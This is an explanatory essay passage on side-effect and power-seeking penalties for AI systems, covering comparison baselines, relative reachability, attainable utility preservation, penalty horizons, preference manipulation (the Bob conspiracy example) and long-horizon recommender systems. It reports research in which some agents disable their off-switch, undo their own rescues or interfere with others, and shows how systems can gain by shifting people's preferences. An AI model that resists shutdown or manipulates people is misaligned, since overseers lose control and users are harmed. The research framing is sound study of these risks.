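If all damage counts, the rule selects plan C, which interferes with the rival. The penalty is then a distant world-state metric, and controlling other people improves the score on it. This incentive grows as the penalty covers more years. If other people cause 20 units of damage every year, ten years of it takes 20 points from any plan that leaves them alone. The rule would then favor a plan that stopped them, even if it delivered nothing.

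The rule picks plan B if the manager counts only damage added relative to doing nothing and treats prevented damage as zero rather than as a gain. Just subtracting the 20 units that would happen anyway isn't enough, because taking the same amount off every plan doesn't change their order. Plan C would get credit for preventing 20 units, score 10 and win again.

With that cap, doing nothing already gets the best possible penalty, so the penalty gives no reason to control harm that other people cause. It can still reward controlling harm that the plan itself would cause. Suppose plan D adds one step to plan A, pressuring everyone downstream to move away, which lowers its score by half a point. If the damage measure counts only illness, plan D scores 9.5 and beats plan B.

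If the penalty is below 0.02 points per unit, plan A still wins, because it gains one point over plan B for 50 units of damage. Discounting can have the same effect. If all of plan A's damage comes in a hundred years and the manager discounts damage by 5 percent a year, the penalty for the 50 units lowers plan A's score by only 0.03 points. A penalty meant to protect the water a century from now therefore needs almost no discounting.

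Carlsmith suggests leaving some of this to people, who can judge a proposal's long-term effects before acting on it. He notes that keeping next year's drinking water safe is much less demanding than making a billion dollars by the end of next year. Most plans don't affect the water, so a manager could reject any plan that would add too much damage and rank the rest by tomorrow's deliveries. This veto gives a plan no credit for controlling other people, but the rule may still pick a plan whose damage falls just under the limit.

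### Choosing what to compare an action with

Researchers have studied the same problem in reinforcement learning. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with two tasks. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

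r(s, a) − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is the distance between the current state and a baseline, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty allows an agent to break eggs for a large enough reward, but not to break a vase just to save a few steps.

If the baseline is the state of the world when the system started, changes that the system didn't cause also count as damage. In one small simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry diner. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. With this baseline, agents with either of the two more refined penalties described below took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, which is a small-scale version of plan C.

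Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi problem but can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back to break. In both tests, agents with no penalty did better than agents with a badly chosen penalty.

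The best baseline in these tests was stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Each change then counts only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

"Doing nothing" can still be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no damage, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. At the depot, if doing nothing meant that nobody came to work, every refrigerated medicine would spoil, so a plan that let them spoil would receive no penalty. It would be better to compare the plan with what an ordinary manager would do tonight, but someone has to define that separately for each task.

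### Measuring lost options and gained power

Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so these methods measure changes in what the system could still do. The simplest measure asks whether the system could return to the baseline state. It fails because one irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In a test where every route required moving a box irreversibly, agents penalized with this measure pushed the box into a corner, which was the more harmful option.

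Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each state has become to reach compared with the baseline, averaged over all possible states. States that have become easier to reach don't count. A box in a corner makes more states unreachable than a box in the open, so its penalty is larger.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replaces states with goals. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of other reward functions and measures how much an action changes its ability to score well on each:

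Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent could get under the i-th reward function after taking the action. The agent uses these reward functions only to detect large changes, not as goals to pursue, and they can be random. In Turner's small test worlds, five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behavior.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner counts gains because an agent that would be switched off if it did nothing can become better able to pursue nearly any goal by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty for losses alone ignores that gain. In tests by Turner and by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents with loss-only penalties disabled their off-switch, while the versions penalized for every change left it alone.

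This makes attainable utility preservation a penalty on gaining power as well as on damage. A manager could approximate it by using the predictor to forecast how well someone could use the depot for a dozen unrelated purposes, with and without each candidate action. Leasing the second building would raise most of those forecasts a little, and seizing the region's sorting hubs would raise them a lot. The added-damage penalty in the three-plan example would not penalize seizing the hubs if doing so hurt nobody.

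Penalizing every change also discourages useful ones. If any change in damage counted against a plan, plan C would score 6, even if it prevented the damage by repairing a neighbor's leaking tank. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can discourage desirable changes more than a penalty on losses alone.

### How far ahead the penalty looks

A penalty has its own time horizon, which can be much longer than the target's. Turner shows that a penalty with too short a horizon can understate the effect of disabling an off-switch. Suppose one of the other reward functions gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because an agent maximizing this reward could disable the switch on the next step instead. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the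 real choice is between staying on and being off for good.

The fix is to follow both futures further, assuming that the agent does nothing more in either. The agent stays on in one future, but in the other it is off and can earn nothing. The gap, and so the penalty, is then close to 250. Turner's planning agents followed each future to the ninth step. Comparing the futures at a single later step can still miss effects that appear after it, so Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

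| Design of the penalty | Known problem |
|---|---|
| Compares with the starting state | The agent prevents changes made by others |
| Compares with never having acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Compares with doing nothing, one step ahead | Delayed effects hardly count |
| Counts only lost abilities | The agent may disable its off-switch |
| Counts every change in ability | The agent avoids useful changes too |

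The full version of Turner's method, with the stepwise baseline, penalties for every change and the longer comparison, passed all five of his basic tests. He later applied the method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. He says he has no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

Forecast maximization makes the longer comparison simple to state. The manager asks the predictor for the expected damage over the next century if the depot takes the action and if it carries on as usual, and penalizes only an increase. Getting accurate forecasts is harder. If the solvent has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the wells but the predictor puts the chance at zero, using the drain gets no penalty. No one can fully check such a forecast until the century has passed.

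### What newer work adds

More recent work has applied the idea to more capable systems but has not solved the problem of distant harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argues that the existing measures suit only simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require observing the full state of the world, which agents on the open internet never see.

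Designers still choose between the options in the table. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an agent that uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes only negative effects. In the older tests, penalizing only losses let agents disable their off-switches.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by using scores from any set of overseers. Its method adjusts the strength of the penalty after each observed failure, so it can't respond in time to poisoned wells that nobody notices for eight years.

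A penalty on harm can make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that ask each other for favors, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5 percent, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. Some of the added safety therefore came from helping less. Automatic feedback about which edits had broken other teams' code seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways, but such feedback depends on harm showing up quickly.

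### Changing what people want

A plan can also raise its score by changing people's preferences, if the target depends on how they react. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, defines this influence using a baseline as well. A system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing, even if the change is accidental.

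Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce such influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. A longer horizon makes slower influence possible and gives it time to produce benefits, as with acquiring equipment. It can also bring the long-term harms of influence into the score, which makes some influence less attractive.

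Their main example of influence that takes time to raise the total rating involves Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system leaves him alone, he rates each step at 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he rates the first step at −100, but then becomes a believer and rates each further step of them at 100.

| Steps that count | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
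| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob becomes the better choice once the target covers at least three steps. A selection rule whose target is his total satisfaction over ten steps would therefore choose to convert him. Its forecasts would still be honest, because Bob really does give the high ratings.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for situations with two possible sets of preferences, a fixed outcome for each action, and one action that irreversibly changes the person's preferences. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change, rated by the new preferences, than it could without the change, then every best policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward only once by making the change, while the gains continue. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's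 case, because he recovers if the system stops.

The theorem depends on adding up ratings that the person gives at different times with different preferences, and philosophers dispute whether such ratings can be added. It also doesn't show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She resents the first nudge, then feels energized and wants more. Many people would accept this but object to what happens to Bob, and no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two cases.

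### When only the short horizon chooses the harm

A longer horizon can make influence less attractive, as with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today, but the reader then trusts the site less and clicks less often. Suppose an ordinary article gets 10 clicks and clickbait gets 15, but after one piece of clickbait, every later article gets only 4. A recommender that counts only today's clicks picks clickbait. Over thirty days, it gets 131 clicks, while thirty ordinary articles would have gotten 300.

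A recommender that looks two days ahead picks the ordinary article today, because showing clickbait first would earn 19 clicks, while an ordinary article followed by clickbait would earn 25. If the two-day window moves forward each day, the recommender faces the same choice every day and never shows clickbait. But a recommender with a fixed thirty-day deadline shows ordinary articles for 29 days and clickbait on the last, because the resulting loss of trust falls after the deadline. A longer deadline would delay the harm, but the harm would still fall after it and so wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues find the same switch at the last step in their version of the example.

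Some ways of influencing people increase clicks only over intermediate horizons. Suppose a site promotes a fad and gets 20 fewer clicks on the first day, 10 more a day for the next five days, and then 10 fewer a day as readers tire of it. Promoting the fad raises total clicks over horizons of four to eight days, but not over shorter or longer ones. Carroll and colleagues construct artificial cases in which the best choice switches back and forth any number of times as the horizon lengthens, and conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

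The manager could instead ask the predictor how today's customers would rate a future, so that changing their tastes would not change the standard. Carroll and colleagues show that this can keep people tied to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown, and can even make them miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life even though he hates it.

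They also propose accepting only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as having no system. This protects Bob, since his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also rules out the nudges to Diana, whose tired self objects to them. In both examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

### Recommender systems that moved to longer horizons

Recommender systems are the closest large-scale analogue of forecast maximization, since they predict how someone will respond to each item and put the highest-scoring items first. Until recently, most used very near targets such as the next click. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube began to explore longer horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an early live test on YouTube, comparing a system that scored items by immediate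 engagement with one that maximized total engagement over a set number of days.

Spotify provides the clearest evidence that the change can be large. Its older podcast recommender ranked shows by the chance that a listener would try them. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a replacement that also predicts how often the listener will come back over 60 days. The score for a new show is

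P(listener tries the show) × E[days of listening over 60 days, if they try it]

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of trying one show, which would lead to three days of listening, and a 6 percent chance of trying another, which would lead to eight. The first show scores higher on the old target, but the second scores higher on the new one, with 0.48 expected days of listening compared with 0.30. In one randomized test, the new method raised listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 percent for the affected users over 60 days.

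One recommendation's effect on months of app use is hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They therefore predict only future listening to the recommended show, which in some experiments cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. The value of a first recommendation can also depend on whether the app brings the show up again later, so the continuation assumption matters here too. The researchers estimate the effect of departing from the existing system and then make one round of policy improvement.

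Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, improved 60-day forecasts for new shows by learning from early listening instead of waiting two months. In a large randomized test, this raised 60-day active days per recommendation shown by more than half for recent releases and by 7 percent for all shows. Listeners tried slightly fewer new shows, a short-term loss that would have counted against the change under a next-click target. Both groups in the test used a 60-day target, so the gain came from better forecasts, not a longer horizon. The evidence about horizon comes from a separate simulation with Spotify data, in which a system that maximized only the number of listeners who returned on the second day kept choosing worse shows.

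*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube replaced a hand-designed ranking formula with one trained to maximize long-term satisfaction. The main measure rose by 0.21 percent, and a better model of how people click added another 0.66 percent. Neither comparison changed only the horizon, and the system learned from just the past few days of viewing. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) uses "long-term" for an even shorter period. It treats people's return to the video app Kuaishou as the long-term result, usually measured the next day. The system increased retention in live tests.

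These results fit the clickbait example, since a longer horizon steered some systems away from items that attract a first click but little lasting interest. We can learn much less from them about Bob, because every measure in Spotify's test counts listening, which rises whether a show becomes a welcome part of someone's week or a habit they would rather not have. A company has a similar problem if it measures the satisfaction of people it has already influenced. The systems also had few ways to gain power or resist oversight, because they could only reorder a list of shows or videos.

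To measure influence, a company could approximate doing nothing by giving a random group of users recommendations that don't adapt to them, then compare how their interests and other users' interests change over a year. It could also describe those changes to people beforehand and ask whether they would want them. Their answers would distinguish a system that finds what people already like from one that makes them easier to please, though they would not settle every case, since Diana would probably refuse the nudges while she was tired.
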